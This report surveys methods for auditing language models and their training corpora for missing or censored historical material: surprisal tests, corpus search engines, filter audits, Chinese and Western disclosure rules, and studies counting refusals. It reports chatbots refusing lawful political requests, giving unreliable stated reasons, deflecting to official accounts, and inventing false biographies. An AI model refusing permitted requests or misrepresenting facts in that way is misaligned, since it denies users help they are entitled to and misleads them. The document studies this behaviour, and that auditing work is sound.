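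A test of courtesy names distinguished Lüshi-1840 from Qwen but did not detect the addition of later records to the smaller models. Educated men in imperial China had a courtesy name as well as a given name, and Liu asked models to match people with their courtesy names, choosing from four options each time. Lüshi-1840 got 82% right for people who died before 1800 and 35% for those born in 1840 or later, a drop consistent with its cutoff, while Qwen's score fell only from 73% to 66%. The three smaller models scored 33%, 34% and 34% on the later group, so adding the later records made no difference. Court records rarely give courtesy names. To find out whether a model trained on a particular archive, an auditor has to ask about the kind of facts that archive contains.

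The tests mostly missed small amounts of leaked text. None would have revealed the four late books Liu found, which made up 0.05% of the corpus. Only one test exposed the much heavier contamination in the failed model, and it worked because Liu knew which later fact to look for. Liu gave that model the names of the Qing reigns in order, up to the one under way in 1840, and it ranked the first character of the next reign's name as the most likely continuation. Lüshi-1840 ranked that character 203rd.

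### One missing event in a well-covered decade

Gaps in contested history are usually much smaller than any of these. A corpus might contain millions of pages about the 1950s, including many about strikes, ports and the police, but nothing about the shooting at Velmar. Most of the words in a passage about the shooting would still appear elsewhere in the corpus. Liu's accidental gap covered about four decades, and the test could average over several hundred paragraphs about them, while an auditor testing for the Velmar shooting might have only one page.

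The auditor would also have no sibling model, identical except that its corpus included the missing records. Without one, an auditor could easily mistake a model with no gap for one with a gap, or the reverse. The accidental gap raised surprisal by only 5% to 10%, and the older model with no gap showed a rise of about the same size when Liu compared it with Qwen.

Developers could release comparison models that differ from the original in their training data. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers one for download, with the same design as Talkie and the same amount of training computation, but trained on modern web text. It would help researchers study the effects of a 1930 cutoff, but not of a single missing event, because that would require two corpora that differ only in that event. Researchers can create such a pair by filtering a topic out of one copy of a corpus, but an outsider can't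 do this for a commercial chatbot.

An auditor without a sibling model could use a modern reference model from another developer, as Liu did. But if both models drew on a web crawl that had missed Velmar, the ratio might stay flat. Using several reference models from different countries would reduce this risk.

Liu's choice of test text is easier to copy. An auditor could look for a chronicle with yearly entries by one author, such as a dockworkers' yearbook, and compare the entry for 1952 with those for nearby years. Using a single author would avoid mistaking a change of author for a gap in the corpus. To look for one-sided coverage, the auditor could write matched sentences in the same plain style, some giving the union's account and others the police's, and compare them across models. None of these studies tested either idea on a single event. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that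 each test would need many sentences about different details, since a few could easily give the wrong answer by chance.

Both ideas also require token probabilities. Nobody trained the date-limited models to conceal anything, so it remains untested whether a model that withholds its knowledge of Velmar would have low surprisal on an accurate account.

The evidence covers English, classical Chinese and Polish, and none of it concerns present-day censorship. For now, relative surprisal looks better suited to detecting that a model lacks a large body of records, such as decades of colonial military files, than that it lacks material on a single event such as Thiaroye.

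## Audits of training corpora, filters and disclosure rules

An auditor who has the training text can search it for mentions of Velmar instead of relying on surprisal. The search takes a fraction of a second, even in a corpus of several trillion tokens. It is harder to interpret the number of matches and to find out what the developer removed before anyone could search.

### Searching trillions of tokens

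*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that can count any phrase in a corpus, however long. It uses a suffix array, which sorts every position in the text by the words that follow. Take the sentence "the police fired and the dockers fled". Starting from each of its seven words and sorting alphabetically gives this list:

1. and the dockers fled
2. dockers fled
3. fired and the dockers fled
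4. fled
5. police fired and the dockers fled
6. the dockers fled
7. the police fired and the dockers fled

All the matches for "the" now sit together, at entries 6 and 7, so the word occurs twice. To find where a block of matches begins and ends, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the edge, and repeats. The four open corpora that the team indexed, which include C4 and the Pile, total roughly 5 trillion tokens, so finding each edge takes about 43 steps. The index takes 7 bytes per token, or 35 terabytes in all.

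*Infini-gram mini* (2025) shrinks the index to less than half the size of the text, but it is impractically slow at finding passages that contain two separate phrases. Audits of contested history often need such searches, because a search for "Velmar" alone would also return shipping timetables, and the word "shooting" may come several sentences after the name.

Both engines match only exact wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) also finds passages in which some words have been swapped, added or dropped, so a search for "police shot the dockers" might return "police shot the stevedores". The auditor still has to think of other names, spellings and languages.

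*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model's answer instead. It finds the longest runs of words in the answer that appear verbatim in the training data, then shows the documents that contain them. If a model repeated the army's account of Thiaroye word for word, the tool could show which training documents used the same words. It is much weaker on paraphrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on those longer than 15, because each new name broke the match.

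### What a low count means

Suppose a search finds 30 documents about the Velmar shooting and 3,000 about a similar shooting a year earlier in Saint-Aubry, another invented port. A censor or a filter may have caused the difference, but journalists and historians may also have written far more about Saint-Aubry. To tell which, the auditor needs an outside estimate of how much they wrote, perhaps from library catalogues and newspaper indexes. The figures here are invented:

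| | Documents in the corpus | Items in outside catalogues | Documents per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velmar | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Saint-Aubry | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1.5 |

The corpus covers Velmar half as well as Saint-Aubry relative to what people wrote about each port, although the raw counts differ by a factor of 100. If the catalogues had listed 2,000 items for each port, relative coverage would also have differed by a factor of 100, and the auditor would have good reason to look for a filter or a blocked source.

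The catalogues also have gaps. If the Velmar police burned their files and closed the newspaper, there would be little to catalogue, and the comparison would make the corpus look fair. It can detect only the loss of material that someone had already published and catalogued.

Yang and Roberts compared two Chinese-language encyclopedias. Baidu Baike, which reviews every edit before publishing it, had 16 times as many entries as Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. Yet for 12 of 18 people whom the Communist Party denounces, including activists and dissidents, Wikipedia had more pages linking to them. Relative to its size, Baidu Baike linked to those 12 people less than a sixteenth as often as Wikipedia did. The counts are rough because they came from Google searches, and Wikipedia's volunteers may take a special interest in dissidents, but a gap that large is hard to explain without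 censorship.

### Training on a censored encyclopedia

Yang and Roberts also tried to create a Baidu Baike entry on the June Fourth Movement, the 1989 protests that ended when troops fired on crowds in Beijing. The site returned an error. For politically sensitive subjects that do have entries, its rules allow only government media as sources.

They wanted to know whether a model trained on such text would learn different associations. They used word embeddings, an older language technology that represents each word as a list of numbers, in this case 300, and gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. Other researchers had already trained one set of embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm.

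Yang and Roberts scored each word by its average similarity to a group of positive words, minus its average similarity to a group of negative ones. Suppose "strike" has a similarity of 0.10 to "stability" and 0.30 to "chaos" in one set, and 0.25 and 0.20 in the other. Its scores are −0.20 and +0.05, so the word has more favourable associations in the second set. The table gives the differences they found, in standard deviations. A positive number means associations were more favourable in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

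| Category | Stability and prosperity versus chaos and decline | General praise versus general criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Denounced people | −0.91 | 0.50 |

The results for democracy and the Party are consistent with censorship. The effect for historical events was weak, and the smaller of the two figures could easily be due to chance. That category combined events the Party celebrates, such as the Long March, with June Fourth and the Cultural Revolution, so opposite effects may have cancelled each other out.

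The figures for denounced people point in opposite directions. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike contained too little about these people for the embeddings to form strong associations. If so, a measure of slant can miss the most heavily censored subjects, because there is too little text about them to show a slant. Their method also required each word to be in both vocabularies, so they dropped six target words that were missing from one of them. Those words may have been the best evidence of omission.

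They then trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same sample headlines but different embeddings. Overall accuracy was similar, but the errors differed. One program using Baidu Baike's embeddings gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. Headlines about historical events showed no consistent difference.

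The study can't isolate the effect of censorship because the encyclopedias differ in other ways too. The researchers expected newer language models to pick up similar differences but did not test any. Others have since looked for government influence in much larger corpora and traced state-scripted news in CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus.

Google's C4 corpus provides a rough English parallel. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". The positive share was 73.2% for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in the corpus's New York Times articles and absent in its Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering model built on C4 showed a similar pattern, though the team did not show that the corpus caused it.

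### What a list of words removes

Dodge and colleagues mainly wanted to know what C4's filters had removed. Google had published the scripts for building the corpus but not the corpus itself, so the team ran them and released three versions: one with all the filters, one without the banned-word filter, and one filtered only by language. Comparing these versions is better than using an outside catalogue because it shows directly what a filter removed. If the version filtered only by language had 30 documents about Velmar and the fully filtered one had 4, the other filters removed 26.

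The word list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the documents it removed averaged about 1,400 tokens and the ones it kept about 430. Long documents are at greater risk because one listed word anywhere is enough to remove them. If each sentence had a 1% chance of containing a listed word, a ten-sentence news brief would have a 10% chance of removal, and a survivor's 200-sentence testimony would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

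The team sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The program that identified the dialects was trained on tweets, so it may have mislabelled many web pages, but the difference is large.

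The audit also gives evidence about whose account of an event a corpus is likely to contain. C4 had nearly 34 million tokens from US military websites and 1.2 million from those of Britain's armed forces and defence ministry. Nigeria has tens of millions of English speakers, but the audit found only 0.03% as many web addresses hosted there as in the United States. Many Nigerian sites use foreign hosts, so the true share is higher, though probably still small.

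An auditor can measure what a word list removed by running the filter again, but a list of banned websites is harder to check if the developer keeps it private. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports blocking 4.6 million domains before processing any text. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that its list of blocked sites includes many harmless ones, because the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Both teams also deliberately removed Wikipedia so that they or others could add a cleaner copy later. An auditor who searched either corpus and found no Wikipedia article on Thiaroye might wrongly conclude that a model trained on it had never seen one.

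### Filters before training and guardrails after it

Stranisci and colleagues compared the filters that developers apply to training data with guardrails, which are models that check a finished chatbot's inputs and outputs. They ran sentences from 102,727 English Common Crawl documents through four filters: a list of slurs, the sexual word list from C4, and two classifiers trained to detect toxic or abusive language. They then ran the same sentences through three guardrails, one each from Meta, Alibaba and an academic project.

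The sexual word list's flagging rates differed widely between groups. It flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The rates were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. The list also flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans. Meta's guardrail flagged 95.9% of those sentences, but one of the toxicity classifiers flagged only 0.4%.

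However, these are percentages of sentences that at least one filter flagged. Suppose 2,000 sentences mention Central Americans, the four filters together flag 150, and the word list flags 149 of those. The word list's rate would be 99.3% by this measure, but it would have flagged only 7.5% of all the sentences. The figures show which filter is responsible when a sentence is flagged, but they are weaker evidence of how much of a group's text is removed. The C4 audit is stronger evidence of that, because its removal rates are calculated from all documents, including those the filter kept.

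Of 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, each guardrail judged between 1.5% and 4.2% unsafe. Nearly a quarter of the unsafe verdicts from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard were for politically sensitive content, a category that the filters don't cover. A developer who used these filters and then added Qwen3Guard could train a model on a political event and then block it from discussing that event. An audit of the corpus alone would miss that this knowledge was being withheld.

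The guardrails also disagreed with one another. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Qwen3Guard and the academic guardrail scored 0.60, but Meta's scored only about 0.3 with either. One company's chatbot might therefore block an answer about Thiaroye that another company's would allow.

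Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. Their reasons included political viewpoints (54 sentences) and first-person testimony (16). The team had chosen many sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the students would probably have agreed with the systems more often on a random sample.

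This audit did not cover historical events, but its method would suit them. An auditor could take accounts of a massacre published by soldiers, survivors and journalists, run them through the same filters, and compare how much of each group's writing remained. The auditor should filter whole documents, as C4's makers did, because one flagged sentence can cause a filter to remove an entire testimony.

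### Chinese rules on data and answers

The four filters come from research and Western developers. In China, the state also sets rules for what developers remove. Its 2023 Interim Measures govern generative AI services, and technical standards specify the details. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* matches the draft standard's rules on training content to Articles 4 and 7 of the Measures. The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The T marks it as a recommendation, but Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance firm, notes that such standards become obligatory in practice when regulators rely on them.

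According to an English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the standard sets these limits (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University):

| What the developer or assessor checks | Limit |
|---|---|
| Prohibited content in any one data source | At most 5% |
| Acceptable items in a manual check of at least 4,000 | At least 96% |
| Acceptable items in an automated check of at least 10% of the data | At least 98% |
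| Acceptable answers from the model | At least 90% |
| Refusals to questions it should refuse | At least 95% |
| Refusals to questions it should answer | At most 5% |

Prohibited content includes pornography, discrimination and breaches of privacy, as well as incitement to subvert state power and anything that harms the national image. CSET wrote that an earlier draft of a companion standard, also headed *Cybersecurity Technology*, treated censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety.

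The limit on sources could create large gaps because a source can be a whole domain. Suppose a newspaper's archive has 1,000 pages and 60 of them discuss a forbidden protest. That 6% exceeds the limit, so the developer must exclude the other 940 pages too, which might include the only coverage of a dock strike or a flood. An auditor who found that a Chinese model had no information about the flood could easily miss the political cause.

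However, the rules don't guarantee that forbidden events are missing from the training data. A corpus can pass even if a check of 4,000 items finds 160 unacceptable ones. The automated check allows 2% of documents to be unacceptable, which would be 20 million in a corpus of a billion. Many would be advertisements or pornography, but a few thousand about one event could teach a model a good deal about it. An auditor therefore can't infer from a company's compliance that its model never learned about June Fourth.

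The set of questions that a model should answer must contain at least 500 questions, including at least 20 on Chinese history. The model may refuse up to 5% of the set, so if the set has only the minimum numbers, it could refuse all 20 history questions (4%) and stay within the limit. The standard also requires technical measures to bring answers closer to "mainstream perception". A company could meet this requirement without any refusals by training its model to give the official account. The model's answers would then suggest that its corpus was one-sided, even if the corpus contained several accounts. It is unclear how strictly the authorities apply these rules. CSET doubts that they can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely.

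### Public summaries in Europe and California

The European Union and California require developers to tell the public about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of it. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, they must name the large public datasets they used, list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, and describe in general terms how they removed illegal content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

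Such a list could reveal that a major outlet was missing. A national newspaper should easily be in the top tenth, so its absence would suggest that the newspaper had opted out or the developer had excluded it. But if a developer scraped 10 million domains, the list would leave out 9 million. A parish website with the families' recollections of Velmar would almost certainly be missing from the list whether or not the developer had scraped it. The list also wouldn't show which of a domain's pages got through the filters.

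California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets that covers twelve topics, according to a court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Those listed in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* include the data's sources or owners, its amount, when the developer collected it and how the developer processed it. The law does not define "high-level" and has no mechanism for checking compliance, as Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes. A developer could probably comply by writing that it had filtered web pages for quality and harmful content. Readers could not tell from that whether the filter had removed one page about Velmar or every page in Wolof.

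Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets and "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. A judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, argues that without such disclosure nobody can tell whether developers have removed data that could help someone build chemical or biological weapons. That is a good argument for disclosing removals, but a high-level summary might not show whether developers removed weapons data, let alone material about a single historical event.

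### Records of removals

Work on data provenance, meaning where data came from and who handled it, has a similar limit. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, has traced the sources, creators and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly ones that developers use in post-training. These records help people check whether a dataset is legal to use or which languages it contains, but they describe finished datasets, whose makers rarely recorded what they rejected. The group's study of crawling restrictions on about 14,000 websites is more useful for finding omissions. If a newspaper began blocking crawlers in 2023, an auditor has reason to expect less of its later reporting in newer corpora.

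The RefinedWeb paper reports discarding about half of the documents for not being in English, 24% of the rest as low in quality and 12% as duplicates. These totals show which step removed the most text but not which subjects lost the most.

China may require the most detailed records of removals. Its companion standard on training data, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), requires developers to record the share of prohibited content in each source they assess and what they did if it exceeded 5%. They must also log the address of each website they use and the methods and results of their filtering. These logs should show which sources a company rejected for political content. Official or third-party assessors can inspect them, but companies don't have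 to publish them, so the outside auditors who would benefit most can't see them.

Like Desai and colleagues, Dodge and colleagues want developers to document what they leave out. Publishing the removed text, as Dodge's team did for C4, is the most thorough way, but their unfiltered version takes up 2.3 terabytes, compared with 305 gigabytes for the final corpus. The removed text may also contain private or illegal material that a developer had good reason to delete. A simpler option would be to publish a table showing how many documents from each domain went into each filter and how many came out. For a contested event, an auditor could then look up the websites known to cover it and see which filters removed their pages. If a website had no pages even before the first filter, the auditor would have to find out whether the crawler had missed it, the owner had blocked the crawler or a government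 had taken the site offline.

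## Audits of refusal in deployed chatbots

Few outsiders can inspect a developer's filtering logs, but anyone can ask a chatbot about a contested event and record whether it refuses to answer. Several teams have done this with many questions and models. Their counts measure how often chatbots refuse, but are weaker evidence of what the models learned.

A refusal can come from the model's post-training or from a separate filter, which blocks either the question before the model receives it or the answer while the model is writing it. Auditors learn nothing about the model's training from a blocked question, since the model never processed it. They can learn more from a blocked answer, because the filter reacted to something the model wrote.

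### Filters around five Chinese services

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues looked for such filters in March 2025. They wrote 80 questions in each of English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated each of the 240 prompts five times. They also recorded the data each service sent to their browser, because a filter's block and a refusal written by the model can look the same on screen.

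| Service | Company | Questions a filter blocked at least once, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 (78%) |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 (49%) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 (37%) |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 (26%) |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 (6%) |

The filters on questions were consistent. Every service except Baidu-Chat blocked the same questions in all five runs, including the Chinese versions of "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and a question about "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June. The filters on answers were erratic. They blocked answers to 349 questions at least once, but blocked them every time for only 29 of those questions. An auditor who asks each question once could easily miss such a filter. If it blocks an answer 40% of the time, an auditor has a 60% chance of missing it with one attempt, but only about an 8% chance with five (0.6⁵).

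When a filter blocked an answer, the service had often already sent most of it to the browser. When asked who leads China, Qwen's service sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, then displayed a content warning instead. Web search was on during these tests, so this doesn't prove that a model learned the blocked material in training. DeepSeek provides better evidence because it skipped the search in 84% of the runs in which the question got through, and the filter still blocked about 12% of the answers it wrote without searching. Those answers came from the model alone, so the filter withheld material the model could state, whether or not it was accurate.

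The models also refused some questions themselves. DeepSeek sometimes gave a stock apology when asked about the Great Leap Forward, the 1958 to 1962 campaign that led to a catastrophic famine. Questions that drew this kind of refusal did so in only about three out of five runs. Ablove and colleagues describe these cases as anecdotal because their study was about filters.

### Nine models and 145 questions

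*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, measured how often models failed to answer, whatever the mechanism. PNAS Nexus published it in February 2026, but the models are older. The Chinese models BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot and the American models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2 date from 2023. China's DeepSeek and America's GPT-4o represent early 2025.

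The 145 questions came from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Pan and Xu asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, though they couldn't complete all 100 with Ernie Bot. They measured three things:

- **Refusal.** A short reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". The limit was 100 characters.
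- **Length.** They counted the characters in each reply.
- **Complete inaccuracy.** A reply was completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of the correct answer. For Gao Yu, these were that she is a journalist and that she was arrested.

When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused 0% of the time, and no American model exceeded 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter replies on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

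About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6% to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan's figure may be misleadingly low. If these percentages are shares of all replies, including refusals, then about 21% of BaiChuan's attempted answers were completely inaccurate (8.3/39.8), compared with about 34% of DeepSeek's.

The list of refusal phrases makes it hard to distinguish refusal from omission. It includes "I do not know", so a model that admitted it had no information would count as refusing. Pan and Xu's keyword count agreed with human judgements of non-response more than 90% of the time, but non-response includes both refusals and admissions of ignorance.

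### Could missing training text produce the same pattern?

Pan and Xu made two comparisons to check whether something other than government-mandated restrictions could explain their results.

The researchers also asked the questions in English, except with Ernie Bot. Decades of censorship have removed much political material from the Chinese-language web. If this missing material were the main cause, the models should have done far worse in Chinese. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between each model's refusal rates in the two languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

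Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss publicly. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these. If the Chinese developers' resources or commercial goals had caused the gap, it should have been similar on every subject.

These comparisons make some explanations less likely, but they don't exclude omission. The table shows roughly what four possible causes would lead an auditor to expect:

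| Possible cause | Chinese compared with English | Sensitive compared with less sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model to refuse | Little difference | Many more failures on sensitive topics |
| The developer removes forbidden topics from its corpus in every language | Little difference | Many more failures on sensitive topics |
| Censors remove the topics from the Chinese-language web only | More failures in Chinese | More failures on sensitive topics |
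| The developer has less computing power | Little difference | Little difference |

Filtering a corpus by topic in both languages would produce the same pattern as training the model to refuse, and China's rules give developers reasons to do both. Pan and Xu quote a report by China's internet regulator that BaiChuan, whose model refused most often, had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for crawling the web. That was in 2025, after the company had released the model they tested, but it shows that corpus filtering is a realistic explanation.

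However, missing text explains wrong answers better than it explains refusals. When asked about events missing from their corpora, the date-limited models described earlier usually produced invented answers and rarely produced admissions of ignorance. A stock apology suggests that someone prepared the model or a filter to handle the subject. Pan and Xu therefore have fairly good evidence of deliberate restriction, but much weaker evidence that the models had learned the answers.

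ChatGLM, which came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models. This adds a little evidence that the rules increased refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might also explain the difference.

### The Nobel laureate who became a Japanese scientist

When Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology and international politics.

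The answer resembles one from a Polish model, trained on text up to 1918, that invented a crown prince when asked about the Berlin Wall. A model whose corpus contained nothing about Liu might well give a similar one. But a developer could also have trained the model to give a harmless false biography, or penalised accurate answers so heavily that the model learned to write something else. Pan and Xu acknowledge that completely inaccurate answers can come from filtering or from sparse training data.

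Repeated answers could help distinguish these explanations. If the model gave Liu a different nationality and profession in each conversation, it was probably guessing. If it always gave the same false biography but varied its answers about people the auditor had made up, deliberate training would be more plausible. This test isn't conclusive, because a model set to low randomness can repeat the same guess. A detailed correct answer in even one of the 100 conversations would be stronger evidence. Pan and Xu have released their data, so other researchers could look for one.

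### Requests that require no knowledge

An auditor can rule out ignorance as the reason for a refusal by making a request that doesn't depend on what the model learned about the event. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) did this by giving models the text of Wikipedia pages and asking them to repeat it. The study used 3,121 pages on 421 topics, including 20 heavily censored on the Chinese web. The models refused 1.2% to 3.9% of the requests overall. DeepSeek refused often on the topics censored in China, while OpenAI's models did not.

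If a chatbot refuses to repeat a page about an event that it has just been given, lack of information can't be the reason. But the refusal doesn't show that the model learned about the event in training. An auditor could combine this test with ordinary questions. If a chatbot repeated an account of the Velmar shooting but got every question about it wrong, omission from the training data would be more likely. If it refused both, the auditor would have found a restriction but still wouldn't know whether the model had learned anything about Velmar. A developer could spoil the test by blocking questions about an event but allowing the model to repeat text about it.

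*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten models, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5. In one experiment, the researchers asked the models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as writing a statement or organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. They also refused more often when a request involved organising people, even in peaceful support of the government.

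A chatbot doesn't need to have learned about a fictional town to help someone there write a petition. If it helps with that petition but refuses the same one for Beijing, gaps in its training data are a poor explanation. This method doesn't transfer directly to history, because changing the place changes the event. An auditor could still give a chatbot versions of one account that differ only in their place names and ask it to translate each.

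The comparison between countries was less certain because it included only eight models, four from each country. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests. But about 17 of the 70 ways to divide eight models into two labelled groups of four would give a difference at least that large (p = 0.243). Pan and Xu's gap is harder to attribute to chance. All four of their Chinese models refused more often than all five American ones, and only 1 of the 126 ways to choose four models out of nine would produce that.

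The newer studies used different kinds of questions, so their figures can't be treated as updates to Pan and Xu's rates. They do suggest that refusals on Chinese politics have persisted in later models.

### Listing the topics a model refuses

These audits all began with a list of subjects that someone expected to be sensitive. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to find the topics a model refuses to discuss without such a list. They developed a program that searches for topics and checks whether the model refuses requests about them.

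The first test of the program used Tulu 3, an open model whose published training data cover 36 types of request that it should refuse. The program found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, according to the paper's summary, though the detailed results add up to 30. Most of the types it missed, such as requests to share a dream, had little to do with politics.

When audited, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters refused requests about Taiwan, Tibet, protests, human rights and sensitive historical events, among other subjects. DeepSeek made this version by further training Llama 3.3, an American model from Meta that did not refuse these subjects. Both models came from the same pretraining, so a gap in Meta's pretraining corpus can't explain the difference, which points to DeepSeek's later training. The comparison doesn't show what was in the corpora of the larger models that DeepSeek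 trained from scratch. Auditors lack this kind of comparison for most commercial chatbots.

Rager and colleagues caution that their program can't distinguish refusals a developer intended from those that arose because the model generalised too broadly from other training. It also requires a form of access that most commercial services don't offer. Still, an auditor can use it to discover refusals that nobody had thought to test for. No equivalent exists for omissions, because a model can't list events that are absent from its training corpus.

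### American models and foreign leaders

Models made outside China also refuse political requests. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, tested ten models, eight of them from American companies. In March 2026, it asked the models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) either have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

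On average, the models refused 34% of these requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the others. The Board sent its requests in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply, and switched off the cloud providers' optional filters.

Refusal rates varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of the requests about restrictive places and 16% of the others. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none. The report's text and its table on Taiwan are inconsistent for several Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, so the rates for those models warrant more caution.

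The reasons models gave for refusing were unreliable, so an auditor shouldn't accept them as evidence of why a model refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping and four of five about Turkey's president, once citing a rule that covered political figures in every country. Yet it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

The Oversight Board could not determine the cause either. The models may have learned from their training text to associate certain countries with legal danger, or developers may have trained them to be cautious. Speech laws can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The study tested requests for criticism, not questions about past events, so it shows that an American model may treat governments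 unequally, but not that it would refuse to describe a massacre in Thailand or Turkey.

### Why refusals are easier to count than omissions

An auditor can usually recognise a refusal from the reply alone, without establishing what happened. In the Oversight Board's study, automatic labels matched human judgements 97% of the time. To find a factual omission, the auditor must know the correct answer, which historians may dispute, then decide which details matter and judge whether the reply contains them. Pan and Xu asked only whether a reply lacked the key facts, yet their measure of inaccuracy agreed with human judgements only 83% of the time.

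A count of refusals can miss evasive answers. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, call outright refusals "hard censorship" and selective omission or downplaying "soft censorship". According to *Refusal Steering* (2025), newer Chinese models often change the subject or give the official account, and searches for refusal phrases miss these answers. Liu and colleagues found more deflection when they made their requests in Chinese. If a developer retrained a model to replace half its refusals with official statements, the model's refusal rate might fall from 36% to 18% without users learning anything more.

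Counting evasions as refusals reduces this problem but requires more judgement. The Oversight Board counted flyers that praised their target or were neutral as refusals. This is reasonable when the user asked for criticism, but a neutral answer to a question about history may be what the user needs. The Board's rates are therefore not directly comparable with Pan and Xu's.

Chatbots refuse some requests for reasons unrelated to politics. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on capital punishment in Indonesia, citing graphic violence, but repeated the page on capital punishment in the United States. Of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals in their first round, 103 cited the length of the text. Others cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying. A chatbot might refuse to discuss the killings at Thiaroye because of a general rule about violence. An auditor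 could test for this by asking about equally violent events that no state or community disputes.

Refusals can also change without announcement. Dai and colleagues repeated their test about every two weeks and found two changes that a single audit would have missed. GPT-4.1 refused Israel-related pages much more often in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing some text about medication abortion in early September. The researchers could not establish why.

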